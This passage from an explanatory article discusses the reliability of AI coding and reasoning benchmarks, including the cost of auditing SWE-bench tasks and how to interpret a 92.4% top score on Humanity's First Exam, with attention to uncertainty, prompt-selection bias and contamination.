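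Some of this would take little work. Moghadasi and Ghaderi added about 30 lines of code to two open-source agents to save the settings of every run in a standard file. A leaderboard could require this file with each entry and show which details are missing, without running any models.

Reviewing the tasks costs much more. OpenAI's screening of the original SWE-bench took 5,097 reviews and still missed many faulty tasks. AI reviewers are cheaper. Auditing the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro would cost about $440 at Auto Benchmark Audit's $0.60 per task, but people would still have to check the findings. A large company can afford this work more easily than a university group, so a strict rule could leave fewer independent benchmarks.

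Openness can also damage a benchmark, because developers could use a public list of the unstated requirements in each test to decide what to train for. But Ganhotra objects that OpenAI published its conclusions about the two SWE-bench benchmarks without a verdict on each task, which makes the work hard to check or reuse. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the number of faults of each kind and the score on the tasks without faults, and to show the full list only to outside reviewers, though the public would then have to trust those reviewers.

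### Reading one score: 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam

Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on Humanity's First Exam with just over 92%, followed by GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. An informed reader would first check what the percentage counts, which is families of four prompts on which the model succeeded consistently. Rojas instead takes it to mean that the model fails on roughly one easy question in 13. The top five models got 96% to 98% of individual answers right, so about one answer in 25 to 50 was wrong.

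Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts, and they looked for prompts on which a failure would seem absurd. The exam is therefore a collection of easy questions that models get wrong, and a model will probably do better on the easy questions people normally ask. Selecting for failure can also let in faulty items, such as those with wrong answer keys or unclear pictures. GPT-6.2 Astra is only about ten families short of a perfect score, so a few faulty items would matter. Someone should read those failures, but only about a fifth of the prompts are public.

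To judge the ranking, the reader would compare the lead with its uncertainty. With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a standard error of up to 2.3 points, so a lead of a point or two could easily be chance. The selection of prompts might also have helped OpenAI. Of the five models used to select them, two were Google's, two were Anthropic's and only one was OpenAI's. If new models inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, the test will contain more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models. However, Google had no obvious reason to design a test that its rival would win.

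The score can't yet show a trend, because this is the exam's first edition. Contamination is an unlikely explanation for now, since Google wrote the prompts in 2026 and has kept most of them private. Future models may train on the public ones, though. Rojas also notes that scores depend on how much computation a model uses for each answer, so later comparisons will need the same settings.

Last, the reader would ask whether the errors matter for the intended use. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, so a company that wants to sort text messages would need the score on text prompts alone. It could learn more by running a few hundred of its own messages through each model several times.
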